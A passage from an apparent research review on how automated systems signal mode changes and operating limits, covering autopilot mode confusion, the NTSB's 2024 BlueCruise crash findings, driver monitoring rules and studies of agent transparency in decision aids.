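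People can also miss a mode change because they don't expect one. The captain of a Boeing 737 reported that in December 2007 the aircraft was turning to a heading of 325 degrees when it hit turbulence from the aircraft ahead. The roll mode changed from "heading select" to "control wheel steering", in which the autopilot no longer turns to a selected heading. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft kept turning until air traffic control intervened, by which time it was about 70 degrees off course. The pilots had chosen a mode, watched it work and then had turbulence to deal with, so they had little reason to read the mode label again.

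Eye tracking, which records where a person is looking, can show whether a pilot looked at the annunciator but not whether they took in the mode it displayed. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, cite earlier studies in which looking at an indication did not ensure that people were aware of it or understood it. They add that people can be aware of something they have not looked at directly. The missing glideslope signal in Sarter and Woods's simulator is an example of the first problem. To find out whether a new annunciator works, researchers therefore have to do more than count pilots' glances. They also have to ask pilots what the mode is or watch what they do after it changes.

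One alternative is to put mode information where pilots already look. Cranfield University's *How eye tracking technology could improve safety on the flight deck* describes a design that keeps the usual labels and adds green rectangles around the values that the automation is controlling. If the automation stops controlling the altitude, the rectangle around the altitude disappears. A pilot can see which values the automation controls without translating an abbreviation. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance* (2019) compared a flight display with added visual cues to the traditional one. It found significant differences between the two displays in how often and how long the 20 participants looked at things and in how mentally demanding they found the task. These results justify more testing of such designs, but they do not establish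 that pilots catch more mode changes. The green rectangles may share a weakness with the glideslope indications, because they too signal a loss by disappearing.

### Marking the changes that nobody commanded

A stronger signal, such as a flash, a sound or a vibration, can make a change of mode harder to miss, but it is also a nuisance because it interrupts people even when nothing is wrong. People also habituate, which means they respond less and less to a signal that keeps occurring without consequences. Pilots can learn to ignore accurate announcements of things they already know, just as they can learn to ignore false alarms.

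On a hypothetical flight with 40 mode changes, 30 follow directly from a pilot's command, eight are routine captures of a target that the crew expected, and two are protective changes that nobody expected. If a chime sounds at every change, the crew learns something new from only two of the 40 chimes, whereas they learn something new every time if it sounds only for the protective changes. A designer can therefore make the important changes more noticeable by signalling the others less prominently.

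When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed amending section 25.1329, its certification rule for aircraft flight guidance systems, it called crews' lack of awareness of "modes, transitions and reversions" a "significant safety vulnerability", Rosenkrans reports. In a reversion, the system drops a mode by itself and falls back on another. US and European regulators harmonised the rule, and the US version, the first amendment since 1964, took effect in May 2006.

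Advisory Circular 25.1329B, the FAA's guidance on meeting the rule, says that when an armed mode engages, the display should add an attention-getting feature, such as boxing and flashing, for a "suitable, but brief, period", with 10 seconds as an example. If the system keeps intervening to protect the airspeed, the indication should be clear and distinct. The circular also says a sound may be warranted when the autopilot is holding a sustained correction for an unusual condition, such as ice on one wing, or is nearing its limits. Some specialists call this "bark before bite", because the sound warns the pilot before the autopilot disconnects and leaves them with an aircraft that tends to roll.

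This is a graded scheme, in which routine changes get a brief visual mark and a developing problem may get a sound. Keeping the mark brief limits nuisance, but the Boeing figure suggests that a brief box alone will often go unnoticed. A more noticeable signal is most needed when a mode reversion at first makes no difference to how the aircraft flies. Riley describes aircraft that switch from approach mode to vertical speed mode when they lose the landing beam, and keep the same rate of descent. This is convenient if the signal comes back, but if it doesn't, the aircraft continues down at that rate whether or not it is heading for a runway. Crews usually discover an unexpected mode change from the aircraft's behaviour, which in this case doesn't change until it is too late to help them. Riley says that a China Northern MD-82 crashed short of the runway at Urumqi after its autopilot had disconnected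 and then reconnected in vertical speed mode.

Deciding which mode changes count as uncommanded is hard. A rule that used the stronger signal only when a mode changed without a recent input from the pilot would have failed at Bangalore, where the pilot's own input changed the mode as a side effect. A better rule would also cover any input that changes the mode when it normally doesn't. Designers can list these cases in advance because they know the system's rules, but they can't list everything a particular crew will find surprising.

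Sometimes an alert about the consequence of a mode change works better than one about the mode. In February 2007 the first officer of a DC-9 was cleaning the controls with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from "altitude hold" to "climb". Light turbulence hid the slow climb from both pilots. A separate altitude alerter went off when the aircraft was 250 feet too high, and the first officer then disconnected the autopilot and descended. The alerter worked without anyone reading the mode annunciator, and it would have worked even if the climb had a cause that the designers of the mode logic had never thought of. However, an alert of this kind goes off only after the aircraft has left its intended altitude.

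### Showing what the system is about to do

Since supervisors have to anticipate the next change, a display should show armed modes as well as the engaged one. An armed label gives the crew a prediction they can check. If "VAPPR" is still armed after the aircraft passes the point where the descent should start, they know that the mode has failed to engage.

But the display looks the same whether an armed mode is waiting normally or waiting for a condition that will never be met. In 1983, Soviet fighters shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace. The crew should have switched the autopilot from a heading to a track calculated by the navigation system. They may have forgotten to select the track mode. Aviation Today suggests that they may instead have selected it correctly, but that the aircraft never came within 7.5 miles of the track, which the mode required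 before it could take over. If so, the crew wrongly assumed that it had taken over. A box around new labels can't help here, because no label changes. The display would have to show the condition that the armed mode is waiting for, or alert the crew when it has waited unusually long.

A pilot can also cancel an upcoming change without meaning to. On the MD-80, a pilot approaching a new altitude might adjust the rate of climb to level off more smoothly. The adjustment switched the aircraft to vertical speed mode, which does not level off at a selected altitude, and removed that altitude from its window on the control panel. Engineers saw this as logical because a mode that keeps a constant climb rate doesn't need a target altitude. Pilots flew through their assigned altitudes a number of times when the aircraft first entered service. The only cue was the altitude disappearing from its window,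 when the pilots thought they had just made a small correction. A message that the aircraft would no longer level off would have addressed this misunderstanding.

### Telling drivers what they have to do

Labels and graphics usually describe the state of the system, so operators have to work out their own duties from it, which drivers often do badly. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding*, tested whether better graphics help by surveying 1,080 drivers who had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. They showed each driver a still image of one of 45 dashboard designs for a Level 2 car.

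The designs combined three elements. The cruise control display had three versions, which showed the gap to the car in front as separate blocks, as a continuous carpet or not at all. The lane keeping display had five, with various combinations of highlighted lanes and a steering wheel. To remind drivers to hold the wheel, some designs showed an icon of hands on a wheel with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel", some showed the icon alone, and others had no reminder.

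The graphics for cruise control and lane keeping had no significant effect on who drivers thought was in control. With every version, opinions were widely spread. Over 30% said that the car was fully performing speed and distance control, for example, and over 8% said that the driver was. The reminder did make a difference when the researchers asked whether drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel most of the time:

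| Reminder on the dashboard | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Icon and words | 94.4% |
| Icon alone | 87.8% |
| None | 82.5% |

The icon with words cut the share of drivers who were wrong or unsure about their duty from 17.5% to 5.6%. Drivers who saw it were also more likely to say that they were fully in charge of steering. None of the three elements by itself changed how much drivers trusted the car. The survey did not measure what they would do on the road.

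The result is weaker evidence against the graphics than it seems. Every image contained the same two small symbols for cruise control and lane keeping, so the study compared different ways of drawing information that drivers could also get from the symbols. The answer options also overlapped. A driver who believed that control was shared could reasonably choose "partly the car", "jointly" or "partly the driver", which probably explains some of the spread in the answers.

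The 82.5% figure for the reminder comes from people who had just been told the answer. Before they saw the image, all respondents read an introduction which said that drivers of such cars still have to keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers who haven't read this introduction might do worse, and it is hard to say whether the reminder would help them more or less than it helped the respondents.

The biggest limitation is that respondents answered questions about a picture, with no road to watch. This is a fair test of whether people understand a display once they look at it, but it can't show whether a driver would notice the reminder appearing after a change of mode, or would still read it after a month. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the hands-on requirement continuously instead of in the pop-up warnings that cars use now. They acknowledge that information on a dashboard can distract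 drivers and that some drivers touch the wheel only because the system requires it. A permanent reminder avoids the nuisance of a pop-up, but people may soon stop noticing it.

*Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* (Czupi and Shi, 2025), a smaller study, found a similar benefit from words. In it, 37 employees of Germany's federal highway research institute watched videos of displays for seven driving systems. One group saw descriptive names such as "Assisted Mode" and, after most systems switched on, a short reminder such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw names that didn't indicate what the system could do, and no reminders. The first group answered questions about their role correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the second. The advantage was especially clear for a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but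 requires them to keep supervising. With such a system, drivers can't easily tell from the state of the car what they are responsible for.

The groups did not differ significantly in identifying which activities, such as watching a film or taking a nap, each system allows, with 53% and 44% correct. So telling people their general role may not be enough for them to work out what they may do, and a display may have to name the activity. The study can't show how much the descriptive names and the reminders each contributed, because they always appeared together.

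Clearer displays have not eliminated mode confusion on real roads. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) analysed the Gothenburg drive with 16 people for signs of this confusion. Each participant used an older display on one half of the route and a redesigned one, with clearer cues and prompts, on the other. The researchers counted 10 cases of mode confusion with the old display and 15 with the new one, all among eight drivers. This doesn't show that the redesign made things worse, because the study was not designed to compare the displays and a few confused drivers can produce many cases. In 24 of the 25 cases, the researchers traced the confusion to a misunderstanding of what the two systems were for. Some drivers, for example, saw Level 3 as just another form of assistance. Drivers who start with the wrong idea can interpret a clear display to fit it, and the explanation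 they received before the drive did not always correct them.

### Using sound or touch when the eyes are busy

An operator who is looking elsewhere will miss a visual signal but can still hear a sound or feel a vibration. Sounds and vibrations also compete less with what the operator is reading or watching. Theories of attention predict that two tasks interfere less when they use different senses.

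In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested vibrating alerts with 18 people who monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on the car or drone, and participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They used camera views on screens, a vibrating vest while the screens were off, or both. The vest vibrated at a point matching the direction each vehicle came from. For the drone, vibrations on the chest or abdomen also showed whether the danger was above or below.

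After each trial, participants rated their own awareness with SART. For the drone, the average score was 15.98 with the screens alone and 21.52 both with the vest alone and with the vest and screens together. Scores for the car differed in the same direction. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three interfaces.

Much of this apparently strong support for touch comes from how the SART score is calculated. The score goes up when people rate the demands of the situation lower. When the screens went dark in the drone task, participants had four fewer camera views to watch, and they rated the demands lower. Based on the average ratings, lower demand accounts for about 59% of the rise in the score from screens alone to vest alone, and higher ratings of understanding account for only about 35%. Averaged over both vehicles, participants rated their understanding significantly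 higher with the vest and screens together than with screens alone, but the vest alone was not rated significantly higher than screens alone. The paper does not report how often participants got the positions and order of the vehicles right, so the ratings can't be compared with an objective score.

The experiment also did not involve changes of mode or test whether touch helps people notice a change. A one-second sound announced the hazards in every condition, so participants always knew when to pay attention. Wang and colleagues cite better evidence for touch from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In one, adding touch to a visual display improved performance, most of all under high workload. In the other, touch worked better than vision for takeover requests when the driver was busy with a visual task.

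Touch can carry only a little information at a time. When Wang and colleagues tested vibrations that swept across the body, people understood them when there was one hazard but became confused when there were several, so the final design used single points. Another study that they cite found that vibrations in a car seat involved a trade-off between how quickly drivers reacted and how steadily they steered. For mode changes, it makes sense to use a vibration or sound to make the operator look, and text to show which mode is now active and what they have to do. But if every routine change causes a vibration, people will get used to it, as they do to a chime.

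### Having fewer modes to show

Removing a mode gives the display one fewer to show and can also reduce the number of functions each control has. According to the accident report on the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 in France, the crew commanded a very fast descent because they believed a different vertical mode was selected. Riley describes the mistake as choosing a vertical speed when the crew wanted a descent angle. If each control had only one function, the same movement could not have set a speed in one mode and an angle in another.

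Boeing has proposed a guidance system with seven modes that cover everything from taxiing to landing, according to Rosenkrans. Its labels describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", and pilots see a preview of a target before they activate it. Each control on the panel has a single function. Honeywell tried to eliminate modes. In its design, pilots build a command from words that air traffic controllers use, such as "cross" followed by a waypoint, "above" and an altitude. Riley, who led the project, reports that pilots learned the system in about 15 minutes. In a test, ten pilots entered route changes in about half the time they needed with a graphical planning tool.

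Speed and ease of learning are useful, but they don't show that mode awareness improved, and Riley does not report whether pilots were less often surprised by what the aircraft did. Simpler controls can also hide complexity. An aircraft still needs protection against flying too slowly, and if the system intervenes while the display shows only "CLIMB", the pilot may be even less likely to notice. Merging modes helps when they behave alike and require the same things of the operator; otherwise, the display has to keep the difference visible.

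## How should a system show the limits of what it can handle?

A driver can know which mode a car is in without knowing what that mode can't do. For example, the dashboard may show that cruise control is on, but not that it won't brake for a stopped lorry. Operating limits are the conditions beyond which a system is not designed to work or is likely to fail. Designers can explain these limits before anyone uses the system, show continuously how close the system is to one, or sound an alarm when it reaches one, and each method places different demands on the operator.

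| Method | What the operator has to do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manual or training | Remember the limit, perhaps years later, and recognise that it applies now | The operator never learned it or doesn't think of it in time |
| Continuous display | Look at it regularly and understand what a change means | The operator is looking elsewhere, or looks at the display when they should be watching the road |
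| Alarm | Notice it, work out what is wrong and act in the time left | Too little time is left, or the system doesn't detect the problem |

A manual takes no attention during the drive, but the driver has to rely entirely on memory, and some of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied couldn't apply what they had learned when they needed it. An alarm requires almost no memory, but the operator may have only seconds to understand an unfamiliar situation.

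### Two crashes into stopped vehicles

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but they must keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this hands-free mode hit stopped vehicles at night and killed three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) reconstructs both crashes.

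In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda standing in the centre lane of a highway and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He had been following directions to a charging station, shown on the car's central screen.

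On 3 March, a Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota to help. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the state's legal limit of 0.08.

Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving. Ford designed it this way because sensors can mistake distant signs and bridges for stopped vehicles, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, has no such cut-off, but it brakes only when the camera and radar together provide strong evidence. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stopped vehicle at highway speed in the dark.

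The car in Philadelphia recorded what its sensors detected in the last two seconds before impact. At first they tracked a moving car, probably one that had just swerved around the Hyundai. Then they detected no vehicle ahead for about a second. They detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet away. That detection had a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to respond.

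### What the drivers knew and saw

The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and that the car might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night. It did not mention the 65 mph rule, and it listed emergency braking as working for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, which could easily give a reader too much confidence. At the NTSB's March 2026 hearing, vice chair Michael Graham complained that carmakers disclose their systems' trouble with stationary objects only in manuals that many people don't read in full, the Associated Press reported.

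The only warnings the drivers received were about where they were looking. A camera on the steering column tracked their eyes, and the car alerted them after they had looked away from the road for five seconds. The driver in San Antonio received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead and in plain view, but the alert was only an instruction to look at the road. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the five-second timer, so the system classified him as attentive and did not alert him again.

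The driver in Philadelphia received one alert, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the system recorded that she was looking at the road. A camera photograph taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators later had another driver look at a phone held in that position in the same model of car, the system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen.

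The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to the driver's distraction in both crashes, along with alcohol and speeding in Philadelphia. The inference is reasonable, but as in Tempe, it rests only on the drivers' behaviour, and people also look at screens and phones when they drive manually. The board's statement that unfamiliarity with the system played no part is harder to accept, because investigators could not find out how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise, and neither driver could have learned the 65 mph rule from the manual.

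Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", Skores reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The company promised to consider the recommendations seriously and, according to Shepardson, pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol. These statements don't answer the NTSB's main criticism that the design allowed drivers to disengage for too long, even when every part worked as intended.

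### What Ford learned before the launch

Ford had evidence years earlier that drivers miss warnings and misunderstand limits. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes company documents from 2018 and 2019 that Ford gave to federal safety regulators. In the 2018 study, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system from General Motors, on a highway in Michigan. The first cue to take back control was a flashing green light, which 80% of the drivers didn't notice, though they did notice later warnings. A quarter wrongly believed that if the automatic steering failed and the car left its lane, the system would steer it back.

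In 2019, Ford tested its own driving system, which was still in development, on a California highway. Sixty percent of drivers wrongly believed that the car would return to its lane by itself. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

The difference between 80% and 10% doesn't show that Ford's warnings were better, because the studies used different cars, and one measured whether drivers missed a light while the other measured whether they failed to respond to a set of prompts. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it then improved the dashboard graphics and messages, and that nearly all participants in tests before the launch understood the critical features after one drive. General Motors said that the 2018 results don't reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with the technology. Even if both companies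 are right, a driver who understands a warning after a test drive may not notice it months later.

### Showing how close the limit is

A continuous display gives drivers a chance to act before an alarm goes off. Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested one for adaptive cruise control in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (2007). A graphic showed the time gap to the car in front, how quickly the gap was changing and how long the cars would take to collide at their current speeds. Its shape changed with these values, so drivers could see a dangerous situation develop without reading numbers.

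A driving simulator experiment compared drivers who had this display with drivers who didn't. In heavy traffic, where the car in front could brake harder than the cruise control could, drivers with the display more often switched the cruise control off in advance. When the cruise control couldn't brake hard enough, they also braked faster and more consistently, and none of them crashed. This is good evidence for displaying a limit that the car can calculate from distance and speed, but weaker evidence for displaying limits that it can't measure.

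*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 59 Swedish drivers used a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group saw a continuous indication of how well the car could drive itself. On average, these drivers took over faster than the other group when they had to, but they also spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

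Drivers can reasonably look away from the road more if the display warns them whenever they are needed, because they can check the display instead of watching the road the whole time. But they then depend on the display as well as the car. If the car doesn't recognise a problem, the display won't give a warning, and a driver who has learned to rely on it may be looking elsewhere.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath also found a benefit in *Improving the driver–automation interaction* (2013). Drivers worked on other tasks in a simulated automated car, which showed some of them a symbol when it was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol kept a longer time to collision, so they had more time to avoid a crash. They were also more aware that the system could fail. Unlike Helldin's drivers, they trusted the system more than the comparison group did, but the average level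 of trust in either study doesn't show whether trust was better calibrated.

In *Automation transparency* (2019), Kunze and colleagues displayed the system's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while drivers worked on a visual search task in a driving simulator. Drivers adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed, were more aware of the situation before critical events and took over more safely. But the display significantly increased their workload and made the search task harder. These drawbacks may be acceptable in a car, but they reduce the benefit of letting the driver do something else.

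Adding sound and vibration did not reliably improve driving in an experiment with 40 drivers in a French simulator. They drove in three sessions over three weeks, and the automation sometimes stopped steering because of sharp bends, fog, worn lane markings or slow traffic. Half had a basic visual display. The others saw a cloud on the dashboard that grew and turned from yellow to red as a limit approached, and a message that explained the cause and what to do. Descending notes and vibrations in the steering wheel signalled that the automation had stopped steering.

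Before the automation failed in a bend, drivers with the richer display spent 10% of their viewing time on the instrument panel, compared with 2% in the other group. They also understood better that the system could not handle every bend, scoring 6.2 out of 10 on this question against 4.3. But they did not steer significantly better after the failure, and they were no better at keeping their distance in traffic or at steering where the lane markings had disappeared.

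The researchers did report better steering in fog with the richer display, but their published averages show worse steering. Drivers strayed 0.43 metres from the centre of the lane with the richer display and 0.29 metres with the basic one. Either the numbers or the conclusion must be wrong, so this result isn't evidence for the richer display. Trust rose more with the richer display, although driving had hardly improved.

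### Takeover requests and what happens if nobody responds

A Level 2 car may hand control back to the driver without notice, but a Level 3 car must request a takeover early enough for the driver to return to driving. ArcaMax reports that Ford plans to introduce a Level 3 system in 2028.

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. A short reaction time can therefore mean that the driver acted before understanding the situation, so researchers also have to check whether the manoeuvre was safe.

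UN Regulation 157 sets international rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. The amended rules require a sequence of steps:

1. For an event that the car can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, it must send the takeover request early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond.
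2. The car keeps driving while it waits. After four seconds at the latest, it must make the warning more urgent and add a signal the driver can feel, unless it is standing still.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. It may start sooner after a severe failure.

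A car at 130 km/h travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared adds about 163 metres, so the request to take over has to come more than half a kilometre before the planned end of automated driving if the car holds its speed. An obstacle that appears 100 metres ahead leaves no time for a handover, so the car has to respond itself, and the regulation requires it to be able to make an emergency manoeuvre. The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over.

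UN Regulation 171, whose original version took effect in September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn them within five seconds if they look away at normal driving speeds. If they don't respond, the car must escalate its warnings and eventually slow to a stop. It must also tell the driver about operating limits it detects. The United States does not apply these UN regulations and has no federal performance standard for monitoring drivers at Level 2.

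BlueCruise already had an escalation of this kind. After the first alerts, it would sound a continuous alarm, add a signal the driver could feel, then brake to 6.2 mph or a stop. Neither driver in the 2024 crashes reached that point. Escalation works well for a driver who has fallen asleep or never looks up, but a driver who keeps looking back at the road can reset the sequence with each glance.

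### Limits that the system does not detect

A car can't warn of a problem it doesn't detect. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered no vehicle ahead between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before the crash, so a display based on their data would have shown an empty lane. A larger display or an added sound would not have helped. Showing the confidence of each detection has the same weakness, because a missed object has no confidence value.

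But a system can warn people about a known limit without detecting the hazard itself. Ford's engineers knew that cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, and the car always measured its own speed. It could have displayed "Cruise control will not brake for stopped vehicles" whenever it went above 65 mph. Designers can look for other limits that depend on conditions the car can measure, such as darkness, rain or the type of road.

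Drivers would soon get used to such a message, since many drive faster than 65 mph for hours. It would also be strange to allow hands-free driving at speeds where drivers need repeated reminders of such a dangerous gap. Limiting the mode to lower speeds would protect drivers who ignore the message, but would make it less useful on fast highways. The NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving up to 80 mph and hands-on driving up to 113 mph.

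Manuals and training should still describe known limits by stating what the car will fail to do. A driver can't learn from "Performance may be reduced at night" whether the car will brake for a stopped vehicle ahead. Complacency can weaken even a clear warning, as can the system's name and advertising. For undiscovered limits, designers can only tell drivers that they must keep watching.

That makes monitoring the driver especially important, because the car can detect that someone is looking away even if it can't detect what they are missing. The NTSB contrasts Ford's system with the stricter criteria of Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme. For its top ratings, Euro NCAP expects a warning after the driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period. The driver has to look at the road for two seconds to reset the timer. The system must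 also detect phone use, including when the phone is held at the top of the steering wheel.

With a three-second threshold, the driver in San Antonio would have received his last alert at least two seconds earlier, while he still had ten seconds or more to react. His brief glances at the road would not have reset the timer under the two-second rule. He might still have crashed, because he had already returned to the screen after earlier alerts. The NTSB recommended that Ford detect repeated short distractions, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and give alerts at intervals that keep drivers from looking away for long.

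Even drivers who look at the road can miss a hazard. The NTSB cites laboratory research in which people briefly viewed driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. People who rarely need to intervene in an automated car may also miss hazards, and no display can rule this out.

Better automatic braking would help in these cases without depending on the driver. A new US standard, which most new cars must meet by September 2029, requires emergency braking to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the system must brake but need not prevent the crash. The NTSB calculated that such braking could have slowed the Ford in San Antonio from 74 mph to about 39 mph before it hit the Honda, if hard braking had started 146 feet away. In a study of US rear-end crashes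 that the board cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

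## Does showing a system's reasoning and plans improve the operator's awareness?

Some automated systems plan how to route drones, how to steer ships around each other or which of a pilot's tasks to take over. Warnings about known limits can't cover every way a plan can go wrong, so the operator has to judge each plan. Many researchers want the display to show how the system arrived at its plan, because seeing the reasons should help the operator spot a bad plan. But reasons take time to read and can make a bad plan look well founded.

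### What each level of transparency shows

In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Its three levels match Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the system's goals and current actions, level 2 its reasons, and level 3 the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, eight of which used this model to design their displays.

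The table shows an invented example, in which a system recommends a route for a drone that has to search a stretch of coast.

| Level | What the screen shows | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone 2 will fly to the search area by the coastal route. Altitude 90 metres, battery 71% | What the drone is doing and where it is going |
| 2 | The inland route is 3 minutes faster but crosses heavy rain, which drains the battery. Battery use counts for 70% of the choice and arrival time for 30% | Why the system prefers this route |
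| 3 | Arrival in 14 minutes with 38% battery, or 26% if the headwind is as strong as the worst forecast | What will probably happen, and how it could turn out differently |

Experimenters usually present the levels cumulatively, so people who see level 3 also see levels 1 and 2. If they do better, it is hard to tell whether the type or the amount of information helped.

A higher level also doesn't reveal every error. Suppose the operator knows that the coast guard closed part of the coast an hour ago, but the system has no record of the closure. At level 1, she can see the problem by comparing the route with the closed area. Level 2 helps her understand it, because the closure is missing from the system's reasons and she can infer that other plans may not account for it either. At level 3, the arrival time and battery figures look normal because the system calculated them from the same incomplete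 information.

### Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues tested the levels in 2016 with people who managed unmanned vehicles, and Stowers and colleagues did the same in 2020. In both experiments, people used the automated advice more accurately when the display was more transparent. They did not take longer or report more workload, and they trusted the system more.

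In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) summarise those results and describe their own larger experiment, in which 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions. On every mission, a program called the Recommender compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover them. It also had to allow for conditions such as rain. It proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions.

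The less transparent display showed students a table with larger rows for more important criteria. The more transparent one also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each criterion. Its bar graphs showed how the Recommender had calculated each score, with a symbol above the bar for every condition included in the calculation. Each student used each display for 100 missions.

Students accepted more of the right recommendations with the transparent display. The difference was 0.70 standard deviations in one group and 0.57 in a second group that was also shown the Recommender's confidence. Students also made correct decisions slightly faster and reported a little less workload. But they did not reject more of the wrong recommendations, so underreliance fell while overreliance stayed the same. If 75 of 100 recommendations are right and people accept 88% of those instead of 80%,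 they make six more correct decisions but catch no more errors. This helps when rejecting good advice does harm, but not when the main danger is accepting bad advice.

Students could see the errors if they looked closely. If the Recommender had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, for example, the rain symbol was missing above the bar, and students had to compare the graph with the map to notice. Some right recommendations also contained small errors that didn't change the answer, so finding an error didn't always mean the recommendation was wrong. These difficulties may explain why students caught no more of the wrong recommendations.

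Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Three of the studies in the 2022 review found that people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones when they saw more of the reasoning. But Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that with more transparency, participants accepted more wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

The effect may depend partly on how reliable people think the system is. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues varied the system's reliability between blocks of missions and told participants about it in advance. When reliability was lower, a more transparent display helped people reject wrong advice and made them less likely to reject right advice. When reliability was higher, it did not help them catch the errors. They suspect that people expected the system to be right and so didn't check the displayed information closely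 enough, which would be another example of the automation conundrum.

### What happened when ship navigators saw the reasoning

Tatasciore and colleagues studied people's decisions but did not measure their situation awareness. Better evidence on awareness comes from shipping, where companies hope to supervise ships that avoid collisions by themselves.

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, gave 34 navigators 16 traffic situations to interpret, half the work of a supervisor who must also decide whether to step in. An automated system had decided how to avoid collisions and running aground. Four versions of its display differed in how much they showed of its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The traffic was either simple or complex.

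Navigators were more aware of the situation with the more transparent displays and did not report a higher workload. Complex traffic generally reduced their awareness, but with enough transparency they still understood the system's reasoning well. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. A workload questionnaire can miss this delay, because people who have enough time can slow down instead of working harder. Navigators can't slow down when a collision is imminent, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful with such displays when time is short.

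The designers worked to show the information that navigators need. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, describes how the designers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn how they avoid collisions, then developed the display in workshops with five navigators. The results may therefore not hold for a less carefully designed display, such as one that simply prints all the information the software uses.

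Operators can also learn some of a system's reasoning before they start, which takes no time during the task. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this online with 72 psychology students who steered a simulated ship. A decision aid recommended turning left or right and was correct about 87% of the time. Before the task, students learned that the aid's recommendations were based on safety, efficiency and the rules for which ship gives way. They followed its advice more often than participants in an earlier experiment (who followed it 71% of the time) and avoided collisions by a wider margin.

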